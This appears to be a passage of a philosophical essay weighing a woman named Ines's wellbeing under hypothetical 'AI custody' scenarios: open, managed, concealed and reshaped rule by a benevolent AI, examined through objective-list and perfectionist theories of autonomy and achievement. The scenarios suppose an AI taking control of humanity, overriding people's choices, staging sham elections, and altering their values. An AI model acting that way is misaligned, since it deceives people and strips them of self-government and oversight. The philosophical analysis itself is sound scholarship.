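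In the table of Ines's desires, deception was a harm in itself because she wanted not to be deceived. Rice argues in *Objective List Theories and Ill-Being* that false beliefs do not directly lower wellbeing, though they may have bad effects and they prevent people from having knowledge. On this view, concealment deprives Ines only of the benefit of knowing who governs. She is no worse off in that respect than someone who has never thought about the matter.

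Ines's friendships and marriage survive both open and concealed custody. Under concealed custody her friends share her false belief, but they are still fond of her. Managed custody does more damage, because the AI can separate friends by moving them, and Ines can't leave a husband she has come to dislike. Even so, an arranged marriage may be good for her. Hooker describes a woman who for years resents a relationship she never chose, then realises that it is one of the most significant things in her life. He thinks the relationship benefited her all along, although resenting it was bad for her. He also imagines Frieda, who for decades has forgiven her moody and sometimes self-destructive friend Markus. The AI could house them together, but Frieda would still have to forgive Markus herself.

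Finnis first described play as performance enjoyed for its own sake, and later as excellence in performance for its own sake, in work or play. Tollefsen distinguishes work from play by the source of their standards. The rules of chess determine what counts as playing it well, but a good cabinet must also hold someone's plates. By this criterion, restoring boats has become more like play for Ines because nobody needs the boats. Redundancy caused that change, and custody leaves her just as free to enjoy the boats. The historian Johan Huizinga, whom Finnis quotes, called play a "free activity", so managed custody might spoil this good if the AI ordered her to restore boats.

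The elections in concealed custody resemble a game, because nothing outside them depends on who wins. But Huizinga thought that players consciously set play apart from ordinary life, so the elections are not play for Ines, who believes she is choosing a government.

Ines can still appreciate beauty in all four versions, unless the AI moves her away from the sea. Hooker, though, doubts that appreciating beauty is a separate good. If beauty is a matter of taste, like the flavour of pears, the pleasure is what benefits her. If beauty is objective, recognising it is a kind of knowledge.

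### Three meanings of autonomy

Philosophers use "autonomy" for at least three things: having a range of important options, shaping one's life through choices that express one's own values, and not being subject to another's will. The table shows which of these Ines has in each version of custody.

| | Open | Managed | Concealed | Reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has important options | In private life | Hardly any | In private life | In private life |
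| Is the author of her life | In private life | Hardly at all | In private life | Only partly, since the AI changed her values |
| Is free from another's will | No | No | No | No |

On Hooker's account, which combines options and authorship, a person has autonomy to the extent that she has a variety of important options and her choices reflect value judgements she has considered at least once. In his example, Jill would lack autonomy if Jack severely restricted her options or controlled her choices by controlling her values. The AI restricts Ines's options in managed custody and controls one of her values in reshaped custody. In open custody it does neither in her private life. She loses her vote, but it would have been one among billions in the free future, so on this account she keeps most of her autonomy.

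A list theorist who thinks open custody is a great loss for Ines therefore needs to count freedom from another's will as good in itself. Hooker's test can help here too. Suppose Ines makes the same private choices in two lives and has the same friends and pleasures, but in one of them an AI could overrule her and never does. Some people will think the life without the AI is clearly better for her, while others will think the AI wrongs her without making her life go worse. Intuitions are much firmer about managed custody, where the AI makes her choices for her.

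Reichlin thinks autonomy may be worth less to people who find decisions painful or lack confidence in their own plans. Such people would lose less in managed custody than Ines does. He adds that they can often learn to value running their own lives if others support them, but managed custody would give them no chance to learn.

### Whether anything can make up for lost autonomy

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that losing autonomy is an existential risk even if the AI acts in humanity's best interests. In his scenario, people let an AI decide what they eat, whom they date, what job they do and how they vote, because it decides better than they would. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian to run someone's affairs. People who no longer make decisions gradually lose the skill, which makes it harder for them to take back control.

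Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) had already argued in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI can do what people intend and still narrow their choices and change their goals. They hold that wellbeing requires agency. Krook goes further and assumes that no reward can adequately compensate for the loss of autonomy.

He supports this assumption with the example of the "happy slave". Defenders of American slavery, such as George Fitzhugh, claimed that slaves were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. But Douglass's reply is evidence that slaves were miserable, which a hedonist would also count against slavery. It doesn't show that autonomy matters more than happiness when the happiness is real. Krook thinks a captive's happiness is never real, but then the example can't test whether happiness could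 compensate for a lack of autonomy. Slaves also suffered violence and forced labour, while Ines suffers neither.

Krook's other main example is the singer Britney Spears, who spent thirteen years under a conservatorship in which her father controlled her money, her work and even whether she could marry. In 2021 she told a judge that she wanted her life back. Her case shows how bitterly someone can resent losing private choices, so it is relevant to managed custody. It is weaker evidence that nothing could make up for the loss, because it is doubtful that the arrangement served her interests. It is weaker still as evidence about open custody, in which Ines manages her own affairs.

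Krook's assumption that nothing could compensate for lost autonomy is too strong if it covers every loss of autonomy. He cites insurance data in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. If the assumption covered driving, people would be worse off giving it up no matter how many injuries this prevented. The assumption would be more plausible if Krook limited it to losing control of one's life as a whole. It would then count heavily against managed custody, but it would apply to open custody only if having no say in collective decisions amounts to losing control of one's own life.

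His worry about skills has some support. In a survey of 319 people who use generative AI in their work, those with more confidence in it reported less critical thinking. But the survey did not measure wellbeing. People in the free future who relied on equally capable machines might also lose these skills, though they could at least change how their society used the machines.

Other list theorists don't give autonomy this kind of priority. Hooker says that we pity people who lack autonomy, unless they have enough of the other goods to make up for it. Reichlin thinks someone can flourish almost entirely without one of the goods, although having it would make their life better.

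### Adding goods and multiplying them

Fletcher points out that two people can agree on a list and still disagree about how its goods make up a good life. One might think that some amount of any one good is enough, and the other that some goods are necessary and no amount of the others can replace them.

The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10. Achievement stays at 5 throughout to keep the comparison simple, and the autonomy scores follow Hooker's account. The average treats the goods as adding up. The geometric mean multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, which returns the result to the 0 to 10 scale.

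| | Free future | Open | Managed | Concealed | Reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loving relationships | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Knowledge | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Autonomy | 8 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Achievement | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Pleasure | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Average** | **7.2** | **6.8** | **5.4** | **6.0** | **6.2** |
| **Geometric mean** | **7.1** | **6.7** | **4.4** | **5.7** | **6.0** |
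| **Average if autonomy is freedom from another's will** | **7.2** | **5.6** | **5.2** | **4.8** | **5.4** |
| **Geometric mean if autonomy is freedom from another's will** | **7.1** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **0** |

Adding and multiplying give nearly the same result for open custody when autonomy means options and authorship. Their results differ more for managed custody, where one good is close to zero. If autonomy means freedom from another's will, Ines has none of it in any version. Adding then makes open custody a serious but partial loss, with a score of 5.6, and ranks concealed custody last because she also lacks knowledge. Multiplying gives every version a score of zero, however much love and pleasure her life contains.

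This implausibly implies that if Ines's life already scores zero, the deaths of her daughters could not make it any worse for her. Hooker avoids this result because he holds that each good benefits a person on its own. He imagines Ajay, who discovers a drink that he can savour every night before bed, and thinks that Ajay is slightly better off whatever else his life contains. A theorist who thinks autonomy is essential could instead hold that a good life requires a minimum amount of it. Lives below the minimum could still be better or worse than one another.

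Hooker also thinks, following the philosopher Thomas Hurka, that the more of a good someone has, the less she gains from having more of it. Someone with many achievements and no friends would benefit far more from a first friend than from one more achievement. To apply this to custody, suppose that the benefit of each good is the square root of its amount. Losing her 9 units of autonomy then lowers Ines's wellbeing by 3 points. If every unit counted equally, the AI could make up for this by raising her knowledge from 9 units to 18. With square roots, it would have to raise her knowledge to 36 units, since √36 − √9 = 3. Ines still loses only part of her wellbeing, but the AI has to give her far more of the goods she already has to make up for it.

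### Goods that leave a person cold

All these scores count autonomy as good for Ines whether or not she cares about it. The philosopher Peter Railton objected that a view of someone's good is "intolerably alienated" if that good might fail to engage her. Ines's granddaughter Pilar, who has never wanted a say in the laws, might be puzzled to hear that her life is worse without one.

Fletcher replies that hedonists have a similar problem. He imagines an ascetic who avoids pleasure for fear of angering his god. If the ascetic feels some pleasure anyway, hedonism implies that the pleasure is good for him, though he doesn't want it. Fletcher also argues that every good on his own list involves the person's attitudes. For example, nobody can have a friendship without affection, or achieve something without aiming at it.

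The same reply works for autonomy as authorship, because Pilar's choices can't express her values unless she cares about something, but it doesn't work for freedom from another's will, which a person could have without caring about it or noticing it. Railton's objection is therefore strongest against the list theorists who judge open custody most harshly.

Reichlin finds this kind of reply inadequate even for friendship, because someone can want her friend to be happy without ever having wanted a friend. He argues instead that most people come to value the goods on the list once they experience them, as shy people often do when someone persuades them to try making friends. Pilar might well come to value self-government after a few years of it, but custody prevents her from finding out. In reshaped custody, the AI may have left Ines unable to value self-government again. Reichlin accepts that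 a few people may never come to value a particular good, but he doesn't think this makes it less good.

A list theorist could also accept that the theory is elitist but maintain that it is true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, so someone can hold an elitist theory and still oppose all paternalism. Even if the AI knew exactly what was good for Ines, that knowledge alone would not justify forcing those things on her.

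Hybrid theories are closer to Railton's view, since they hold that a good on the list benefits someone only if she also enjoys or wants it. The philosopher Joseph Raz holds that wellbeing consists in the whole-hearted and successful pursuit of worthwhile goals. He thinks even the pleasure of lying in the sun adds nothing to the wellbeing of someone who has no particular interest in sunbathing. Hooker disagrees, because Ajay's nightly drink seems to benefit him even if it has nothing to do with his goals.

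Raz's theory is fairly lenient about managed custody. He allows that people can benefit from relationships they didn't choose and can't leave, if they control how they take part and do so without resentment or self-hatred. Ines's assigned marriage could meet these conditions. Her political activity in concealed custody does not benefit her in the same way, because she can't succeed in helping to govern.

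Hybrid theories also treat reshaped custody differently from the theories based on desire. In the free future, Ines has a say in the laws and cares about it, so having a say benefits her. She has no say in open or reshaped custody, though in open custody she still cares about having one. She misses out on the same benefit in both, so removing her wish does not make her better off unless the theory also counts frustration as a harm. But if she had always found politics dreary, losing her say would not make her worse off, because it would not have benefited her in the free future.

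## Achievement when AI does every task better

Most objective lists include achievement, and the invented scores for Ines's life give it 5 out of 10 both under custody and in the free future. An AI that does every task better might lower that score in all of these futures, and custody might lower it further. Telling the two effects apart requires an account of what an achievement is.

The philosopher Gwen Bradford gave an influential account of achievement in her book *Achievement* (2015). As Karlan explains in *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, Bradford thinks an achievement is a difficult process that ends in a product or outcome the person competently causes. Climbing Everest is an achievement, but riding a helicopter to the summit isn't, although both end in the same place. Causing something competently requires having enough justified true beliefs about what one is doing,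 so a cook who discovers a medicine by accidentally knocking over two jars doesn't meet this condition.

Bradford thinks achievements get much of their value from their difficulty. If two novelists write equally good books, one easily and the other despite great personal and professional obstacles, she thinks the second has done something more valuable. Her theory is about what makes achievements valuable in themselves, and leaves open whether they improve the achiever's own life. Dietz (2023), in *Too Easy, Too Good, Too Late?*, and many objective-list theorists claim that they do.

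Neither of Bradford's conditions depends on what anyone else can do. Ines needs months of skilled work to replace the ribs of a fishing boat, and she understands what she is doing. A machine that could finish the job in an afternoon doesn't make her work easier unless she uses it. On Bradford's account, the repair is still her achievement.

### Lee Sedol's retirement

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Lee retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". Karlan asks what loss could justify giving up.

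One possible loss is that no human can be the best at Go any more, but Karlan thinks this matters little. If the universe contained only five Go players, all of them bad, one might be the greatest of all time, but holding that title would be worth almost nothing. If two brilliant players played a long series and the same one always won by a tiny margin, nearly all the value would be in the games themselves. Karlan also points out that a fighter jet can outpace Usain Bolt without making his running less impressive. A jet achieves nothing by flying fast, and Karlan doubts that AlphaGo achieves anything either, because Go is easy for it and it probably doesn't act for reasons.

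The AI in Ines's world is less like a jet, because it plans and cares about her interests, so it may well act for reasons. But Karlan also argues that human reasoning would be no less worth developing if people discovered aliens who could reason as humans do. It is hard to see why this would change if the aliens reasoned better.

AI might also make achievements too easy, because a player with an AI tutor can quickly reach a level that used to take many years. Karlan expects players to respond by aiming higher, as gymnasts have done since the 1940s. Chess programs have outplayed the best humans for more than twenty years, yet chess has become more popular, and grandmasters have borrowed new openings from the programs. This popularity shows that Lee's reaction isn't inevitable, though it doesn't prove that chess has kept its value.

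Making life easier can increase achievement. Karlan borrows an example from the philosopher Sukaina Hirji, who imagines a brother and sister in Elizabethan England, both gifted poets. The brother has time and encouragement, and he writes great poems. The sister has to fit her writing around housework, and her poems are worse. The housework seems to have prevented her from achieving what she could have, so an AI that did it for her would have helped. This counts against the view that difficulty always adds value, since on that view her struggle would help to make up for the flaws in her poems.

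Karlan takes more seriously a third possibility, that people will stop doing the activity. Working out how a protein folds used to take great skill, and universities paid biologists to do it because the results were useful. Now that the program AlphaFold predicts protein structures, universities have less reason to pay for that skill. Ines doesn't depend on a salary, so she can go on restoring boats in both the free future and open custody, although under custody the AI could refuse her the timber.

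### When nobody needs the result

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that automation creates "achievement gaps" at work. *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) lists the four features they think make achievements meaningful: the value of what someone produces, her part in producing it, how much effort and sacrifice it takes, and whether she acts voluntarily. Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation tends to reduce the first three. One of their examples is an Amazon warehouse worker who follows a route chosen by an algorithm and doesn't dare to change it.

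Scripter replies that this shows only that some opportunities for achievement will disappear. People will achieve less at work overall only if automation removes more opportunities than it creates. This is a good reply to predictions about the next few decades, but it is much weaker in Ines's world, where an AI could do any new job better too.

Ines still keeps more of what makes work an achievement than the warehouse worker does. She chooses to restore the boat, she does the work herself, and it takes her months of effort. Only the value of the product has fallen, since the AI could supply as many boats as anyone wanted. In managed custody she could also lose her free choice of work, the one feature of achievement that Danaher and Nyholm don't expect automation to reduce.

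O'Brien (2025), in *All Play and No Work?*, is more pessimistic about work that people value for its own sake, such as philosophy, science and art. If AI can do this work more efficiently, people will have less incentive to do it, and humanity may lose many of its skills. O'Brien argues that even for those who carry on, the mere existence of the AI undermines the meaning and value of their work.

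Dietz's idea of a contribution, an achievement that makes the world better than it would otherwise have been, helps to explain why someone might accept O'Brien's conclusion. Suppose the gods let Sisyphus's boulder stay at the top of the hill, where builders will use it for a temple, but they also send Heracles, who could easily push it up. Sisyphus can still push the boulder himself, and his work would meet both of Bradford's conditions for an achievement. But it wouldn't be a contribution, because the temple would get its stone without him. O'Brien's conclusion is therefore plausible for contributions but much less so for achievements in general.

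Many careers already fail Dietz's test. An entrepreneur whose yogurt is a great success might worry that, without her, people would be just as happy eating some other yogurt. Dietz thinks her doubts are sensible, although her life is still better in some way than that of someone who has achieved nothing. If AI made human work redundant, nearly everyone would be in her position.

Lederman argues in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* that being first doesn't matter in itself. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life was worse, because he was the one who relieved human suffering. This is convincing, but the alien never offered its penicillin to humans. If it had been ready to supply the drug, Fleming's work would have been pointless, like Sisyphus's. An AI that does every task better would likewise be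 ready to supply what people were working to produce.

Lederman accepts that it would be a real loss if people's work were no longer needed, because helping people who need it makes the helper's own life go better. But he thinks other goods would more than make up for this loss. Many jobs are bad, and he calls it a strange narcissism to regret the end of disease because it takes away one's chance to be a hero. He compares his sadness to grief for the dialects that young people no longer speak in Val Camonica, a valley in the Italian Alps. Older people can mourn those dialects without wanting to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

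Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, argues that other goods can't always make up for lost work. People build their identities around particular projects over many years, in societies that treat a job as a sign of worth. A surgeon who loses her vocation at fifty may get little comfort from learning that painting is just as worthwhile. Scripter is writing about the transition to a world without work, so the argument applies more to Ines's generation than to her granddaughter Pilar's, and it applies equally to the free future.

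### Solving a problem and understanding it

Mathematicians already face a version of this change. In September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration. One of them, Tao (2026), posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems a week earlier. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they say that solving problems was only ever a tool and a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They fear that many answers announced in a rush could damage the process by which mathematicians discuss new ideas, simplify them and eventually teach them to students.

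If they are right about the goal, an important kind of achievement can survive redundancy. Only one person or machine can be the first to prove a theorem, but any number of people can come to understand it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, gives an example from his own childhood. At about eleven he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and started by looking at the differences between successive cubes:

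| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences of those | 12, 18, 24 |
| Differences again | 6, 6 |

He noticed that the same thing happens with any power *n*. After enough steps, every difference is *n*!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, which is 6 for cubes. Other mathematicians had known this long before, and it didn't lead him to a proof. But when he later studied the subject, he understood it much better for having found the pattern himself. The discovery was difficult and his own, so it was an achievement even though it added nothing to human knowledge.

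Gowers didn't sign the declaration, partly because he thinks it treats one mathematical temperament as the right one. Some mathematicians solve problems mainly in order to understand, while others, including Gowers, lean towards valuing understanding as a means of solving problems. AI takes away much more from the second group. There is also some dispute about what understanding requires. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. In his view, working out what an AI's proof means could be a task for a whole community.

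Mathematicians could also reward other kinds of work. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for new and compelling "motivated explanations", much as people have received it for proving open problems. However, an AI that does every task better would also write better explanations, so explaining a theorem to others would no longer be a contribution in Dietz's sense. Coming to understand the theorem would still be an achievement.

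### Games and worthwhile ends

People who no longer need to do anything could still play games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A game has a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Its rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal, so a golfer can't just walk to the hole and drop the ball in. The player accepts the rules because they make the activity possible. Lederman prefers to call such activities "artificial projects", since they include things like racing to the South Pole on skis. Restoring boats fits the definition if Ines turns down the machine for the challenge of doing the work by hand.

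Thomas Hurka used Suits's definition to explain why games are worth playing. Getting a ball into a hole has no value in itself, so Hurka thinks the value of golf comes from its difficulty. He compares achievement with knowledge. A deep explanation connects many facts to one principle, and a difficult game requires a player to combine many steps toward one goal. But as Dietz notes, Hurka also thinks an achievement is worth more if its product is valuable. On this view, curing a disease is better than winning an equally difficult chess match, so games could replace only part of what people lose.

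Tasioulas, in *Why AI could transform all jobs into BS*, reaches a similar position from a theory of work. He suggests that the core good of work is achievement, which he defines as using human powers to meet difficult challenges for a worthwhile end. Achievement is more valuable when the challenge is harder and the end more worthwhile. He lists play as a separate good, so more play does not in itself make up for less achievement. A character in Suits's book shares this worry, saying that people like to build houses and do research to some purpose, "not just for the hell of it". O'Brien also rejects a "utopia of games" and thinks the threat to meaning is a reason to slow AI development.

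An end can be worthwhile without being necessary, though. Nobody in Ines's town needs her choir, but a good performance is beautiful and gives the audience pleasure. Even if a machine could sing better, the choir aims at something more valuable than getting a ball into a hole. Many activities in a world without work would be like this, so Hurka's and Tasioulas's doubts about games don't apply to all of them.

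### Bostrom's five defences

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, the earlier example of people who are redundant but not powerless, describes redundancy that extends well beyond jobs. Tiny robots could exercise someone's body while she slept, and an AI could edit new knowledge into her brain, so even training and study would become unnecessary. Gowers would not need to play with cubes to understand them.

Bostrom proposes five defences against the charge that such lives would be empty. The first is pleasure, which technology could greatly increase. The second is the texture of experience, since people could enjoy things that are beautiful or profound as well as pleasant. Third, people could stay active by doing things for their own sake, and fourth, they could set themselves artificial purposes, as players of games do. The fifth defence is that relationships and traditions would still give people purposes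 they hadn't invented. If Ines's daughter wants her mother to sing at her wedding, a machine with a better voice can't take Ines's place. Ines makes a real difference by singing, so she can make contributions in Dietz's sense even when machines do every task better.

In his review of the book, Matthew Hammerton finds a gap in this defence. Bostrom suggests that rich experiences might compensate for a lack of meaning, but he doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other, so nobody can tell whether they would be enough. Bostrom also argues that people could live meaningfully by loving and appreciating what is good, even if they no longer produced any of it. Hammerton replies that Bostrom shows this theory of meaning is plausible but doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals.

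Most of these defences work as well in open custody as in the free future. Ines still has her pleasures, her choir, her boats and her daughter's wedding. Only the fifth is weaker, because traditions of self-government, such as the town council her neighbour Renata sat on, no longer decide anything. Managed custody can do more harm, because the AI could move her away from the people who want her at their weddings.

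### What powerlessness closes off

As Renata's case showed, people who get good laws from an AI have not governed themselves. Self-government differs from proving theorems or building boats in that a machine can't do it for people. In the free future, humans can still govern themselves however capable AI becomes. Custody takes away one of the few difficult and important tasks that would still have needed them.

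The table compares several achievements. It assumes that the AI in open and concealed custody allows people the materials they need.

| Achievement | Free future | Open custody | Managed custody | Concealed custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being first to prove a major theorem | No | No | No | No |
| Coming to understand the proof | Yes | Yes | If the AI allows it | Yes |
| Restoring a boat or winning at chess | Yes | Yes | If the AI allows it | Yes |
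| Founding a choir | Yes | Yes | If the AI allows it | Yes |
| Founding a court or a parliament | Yes, with others | No | No | No, though people may think so |
| Reforming the law | Yes, with others | No | No | No, though people may think so |
| Deciding whether humans settle other planets | Yes, with others | No | No | No, though people may think so |

The first row shows the effect of redundancy, and the last three show the effect of losing control. Reshaped custody matches open custody in every row. But Lederman mentions another task, forming one's own character, that he thinks no machine can take over. In reshaped custody, the AI has done part of that too.

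How much this matters to someone's wellbeing depends on what she would have done in the free future. Suppose that 0.5 of Ines's 5 points for achievement there would come from her small part in governing. Open custody then reduces her achievement score to 4.5 and her average across the five goods on the list from 6.8 to 6.7. If a born reformer would have earned half of her 5 points in politics, open custody reduces her achievement score to 2.5 and her average to 6.3. These losses are in addition to any loss of autonomy, and a list theorist could easily count the same loss twice. Scripter thinks that when workers become subservient to AI, the problem is better described as an "autonomy gap" than as an achievement gap. To avoid double counting, a list theorist should count Ines's lost vote under achievement only to the extent that governing would have been difficult and she and others would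 have done it well.

Self-government might not be very difficult in a future where people keep control but AI does every task better. If voters approve whatever their AI advisers recommend, they achieve little by using that control. Politics would remain demanding only if people insisted on working out some questions for themselves.

People in the free future could also forbid machines to do certain jobs so that humans were needed again, but the advantage of this is limited. Tasioulas compares such jobs to the unnecessary ones the Soviet government created. Cordasco and Véliz (2025), in *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, argue that people can't base their self-esteem on a role they know a policy is preserving artificially. Dietz thinks it is misguided to bring back problems so that people have something to solve.

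The medallists' complaint better illustrates what control is good for. The medallists want people to use AI in mathematics in ways that serve understanding, rather than ban it, and they write that the outcome will depend largely on the humans who control the technology. In open custody, mathematicians could still adopt Sanderson's proposal, because they can decide whom to honour. But if the AI kept publishing proofs faster than anyone could absorb them, they could only ask it to stop.

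### The climber who cannot fail

Under custody, the AI might leave people a difficult task and still make sure that it ends well. Suppose Ines's elder daughter, Leonor, climbs a sea cliff close to the limit of her ability. A rescue drone follows her, and she can't send it away. If she fell, it would catch her and carry her to the top. She climbs the whole route and the drone never touches her.

The success is still hers by Bradford's standards. The drone didn't make the cliff any less steep, and her own skill got her up it. The drone guaranteed that she would reach the top, but if it had carried her there, she would have been like the helicopter passenger on Everest. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt made a similar point about moral responsibility. He imagined a man who does something for his own reasons, unaware that another person would have made him do it if he had decided otherwise. The man is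 still responsible for what he does because the other person never intervenes.

The drone may make the climb slightly easier, since it is easier to stay calm when a fall can't kill you. But few people think that climbers who use ropes, as climbers long have, haven't really climbed the mountain. It would be more serious if the drone had secretly steadied Leonor's foot at the hardest point. She would then be wrong about how she got up, and on Bradford's account she would have caused her success less competently. Politicians in concealed custody are in a much worse position, because they cause none of the results that matter.

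The verdict also changes if the climb has a further purpose. Suppose Leonor is carrying insulin to a man stranded at the top, and the drone would deliver it just as quickly if she failed. Like Sisyphus, she has achieved something difficult without making the outcome better. Dietz cites the philosopher Julia Nefsky's view that people can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. On that view, Leonor helped the man because he received the insulin from her, but he didn't need her to climb the cliff.

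An AI could treat a whole town this way, letting its council make the laws and stepping in only to prevent disasters. This would be milder than open custody. If the AI never had to step in, the council's successes would seem to belong to its members, as the climb belongs to Leonor. But Leonor and the drone agree about what counts as failure, and the council and the AI might not. If the AI thought keeping the town's dangerous old harbour would be a disaster, the council could not keep it, however well its members argued. Leonor would be in a similar position if she decided halfway up to go home and the drone carried her to the top anyway.

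## Perfectionism: using practical reason when little depends on it

Objective-list theorists can say that Leonor's climb is good for her because achievement is on their list. Perfectionists also explain why achievement belongs there. They think a good life develops and uses the capacities central to human nature, and a hard climb uses several of them, including planning and willpower. This makes perfectionism more demanding than an objective-list theory. A list theorist can add beauty simply because it seems good for people, but a perfectionist has to show which human capacity people develop or use when they appreciate beauty.

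Dorsey (2024), in *Prudential Perfectionism*, introduces the idea by comparing himself with his cat. Hunting birds is good for the cat, while successful projects and close relationships are good for Dorsey, and part of the explanation must be that they are different kinds of creature. Aristotle argued similarly in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that the characteristic human activity is using reason, so a good human life consists in using it well. Having a good mind is not enough, just as the Olympic prize goes to those who compete, not to stronger people in the crowd. So Ines would not flourish merely because she could govern wisely if given the chance.

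Open custody takes away some of the largest decisions people could use their intelligence on, though it doesn't make anyone less intelligent. A perfectionist has to ask whether people can fully use practical reason, the capacity to choose ends and work out how to reach them, when nothing large depends on their choices.

### How Hurka grades people's ends

Thomas Hurka's book *Perfectionism* (1993) gives the best-known modern version of the theory. Hurka thinks reason is essential to humans and has a theoretical and a practical side. People use theoretical reason well by knowing many connected truths, and practical reason well by achieving many connected goals. He grades goals by their extent and by how they fit together, whatever they are about. He refines both measures in his lecture *Degrees of Value in Knowledge and Achievement* (2024).

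A goal has greater extent if it covers more time, places and people. Hurka suggests this may be why Aristotle treated political life as the prime example of a practical life. One vote by a member of parliament can affect a whole society for decades. Ines would never have had that much influence in the free future. But Hurka also finds value in working with many others toward a shared goal, so she would have gained something from her small part in governing. She can still have other goals that reach beyond her lifetime, such as passing on the choir's songs. Hurka thinks Scheffler greatly exaggerates how much people's activities depend on future generations, and would go on playing golf and doing philosophy even if there were none. But he agrees that keeping a tradition going has value.

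Hurka isn't sure how much a goal's extent matters. He thinks the number of other goals a person achieves as means to it may matter more. In his deliberately simple model, each achieved goal is worth 1 unit, plus 1 for every goal that served as a means to it. Suppose Ines wants to sail an old boat across the bay and needs a sound hull and a working rig. For the hull she replaces the ribs and seals the planks, and for the rig she shapes a mast and sews a sail. The four small tasks are worth 1 unit each, the hull and the rig 3 each, and the crossing 7. The total is 17, compared with 7 for seven unconnected goals.

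Open custody leaves Ines all 17 units. Suppose Renata wants to change the fishing laws and organises her work as Ines does, with a well-drafted bill and the support of the fishing crews as the two goals in the middle. If she succeeds, she also has 17 units. If she does everything well but parliament rejects the bill, Hurka's model halves the value of her main goal from 7 to 3.5 and leaves the other 10 units unchanged, so she has 13.5.

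Suppose Renata campaigns under open custody, knowing that the AI will ignore her. In the lecture before, *Knowledge and Achievement as Organic Goods*, Hurka (2024) argues that pursuing a goal competently means choosing means whose chance of success is close to the best available and not negligible. An Olympic sprinter with a 30 per cent chance of winning can pursue the gold medal competently, but buying a lottery ticket is not a competent way to pursue a fortune. Renata has no chance, so her main goal adds nothing and she has 10 units. Under concealed custody, she has good evidence that she might win. She then has 13.5 units if competence depends on her evidence, the same as after an honest defeat in the free future, but 10 if it depends on her real chances.

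Goals that organise many years of someone's life score well on both measures, and managed custody threatens these goals most. When the AI moves Marek from his workshop to an orchard, it cuts off whatever his earlier work was leading to. Hurka thinks a life without one organising goal can still be very good if it contains enough demanding work. He contrasts B.B. King, who played the blues in much the same way throughout his career, with Bob Dylan, who kept changing styles. But Dylan chose his changes, and neither of Hurka's measures depends on who chose a goal. If Marek devoted himself to the orchard for thirty years, that work could score as highly as his violin-making. A perfectionist who finds this unacceptable can count self-direction as a good too. In his encyclopedia entry *Perfectionism* (2021), Hurka notes that versions of the theory that do this favour liberty.

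### Kraut and growing up under custody

In *What Is Good and Why* (2007), Richard Kraut argued that people flourish by developing their physical, sensory, emotional and social powers as well as their intellectual ones, and by enjoying their use. His more recent work bases wellbeing on experience instead. In *Perfection and Success*, von Kriegstein calls the 2007 view a close relative of perfectionism rather than a form of it, because Kraut doesn't try to derive what is good for people from a value-free description of human nature.

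Ines's daughters could develop most of these powers in open custody, where they would learn to swim, sing, argue and look after other people. Their judgement is more at risk, because children usually develop it by taking on bigger decisions as they get older. In open custody they could keep taking on bigger decisions until they ran their own households, but no further. In managed custody they would stop much sooner, since even as adults they would never decide where to live or whom to marry. How much this matters depends on whether practical reason needs large decisions or only difficult ones.

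### Three views of what practical reason needs

Imagine two pilots dealing with the same engine failure, one in a simulator and the other with two hundred passengers on board. They notice the same warnings, weigh the same options and choose the same runway. If practical reason requires only hard deliberation, they use it equally well. But it might also require achieving one's ends in the world, or having final responsibility, so that nobody else can overrule the decision. The table applies these three standards to the pilots, to a citizen whose vote is only advice to the AI, and to a parent.

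| | Deliberates hard | Achieves her ends | Has final responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot in a simulator | Yes | Only passes a test | No |
| Pilot in flight | Yes | Yes, if she lands safely | Yes |
| Citizen with an advisory vote | If she studies the question | Only if the AI acts on her advice | No |
| Parent in open custody | Yes | Often | From day to day, though the AI could step in |
| Parent in managed custody | About fewer things | In smaller matters | No |

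Von Kriegstein thinks perfectionists should say that deliberation and effort are enough. He imagines two equally strong candidates who apply to the University of Southern California in successive years. The university accepts one and rejects the other only because it gave an unusual number of places to rowers in the second year. Only one candidate has achieved something, but both seem to have used their capacities equally well. The same could be true of the two pilots, and of a citizen who thinks hard about a vote that the AI ignores.

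On this view, Ines loses very little in open custody. She can think about the laws as hard as she likes, and she has plenty to decide in her private life. Even managed custody might be good for her if the AI set her enough difficult problems, perhaps in simulators. Von Kriegstein admits that the view conflicts with what most people think, which is that success matters too. When the Wright brothers flew, their local newspaper praised their persistence and hard work, but praised their success "above all". There is also a practical problem because, as Mill argued, few people think hard about public questions when their thoughts can have no effect. The pilot in the simulator takes the exercise seriously because she expects to fly a real plane one day, but citizens in open custody have no prospect of making real public decisions.

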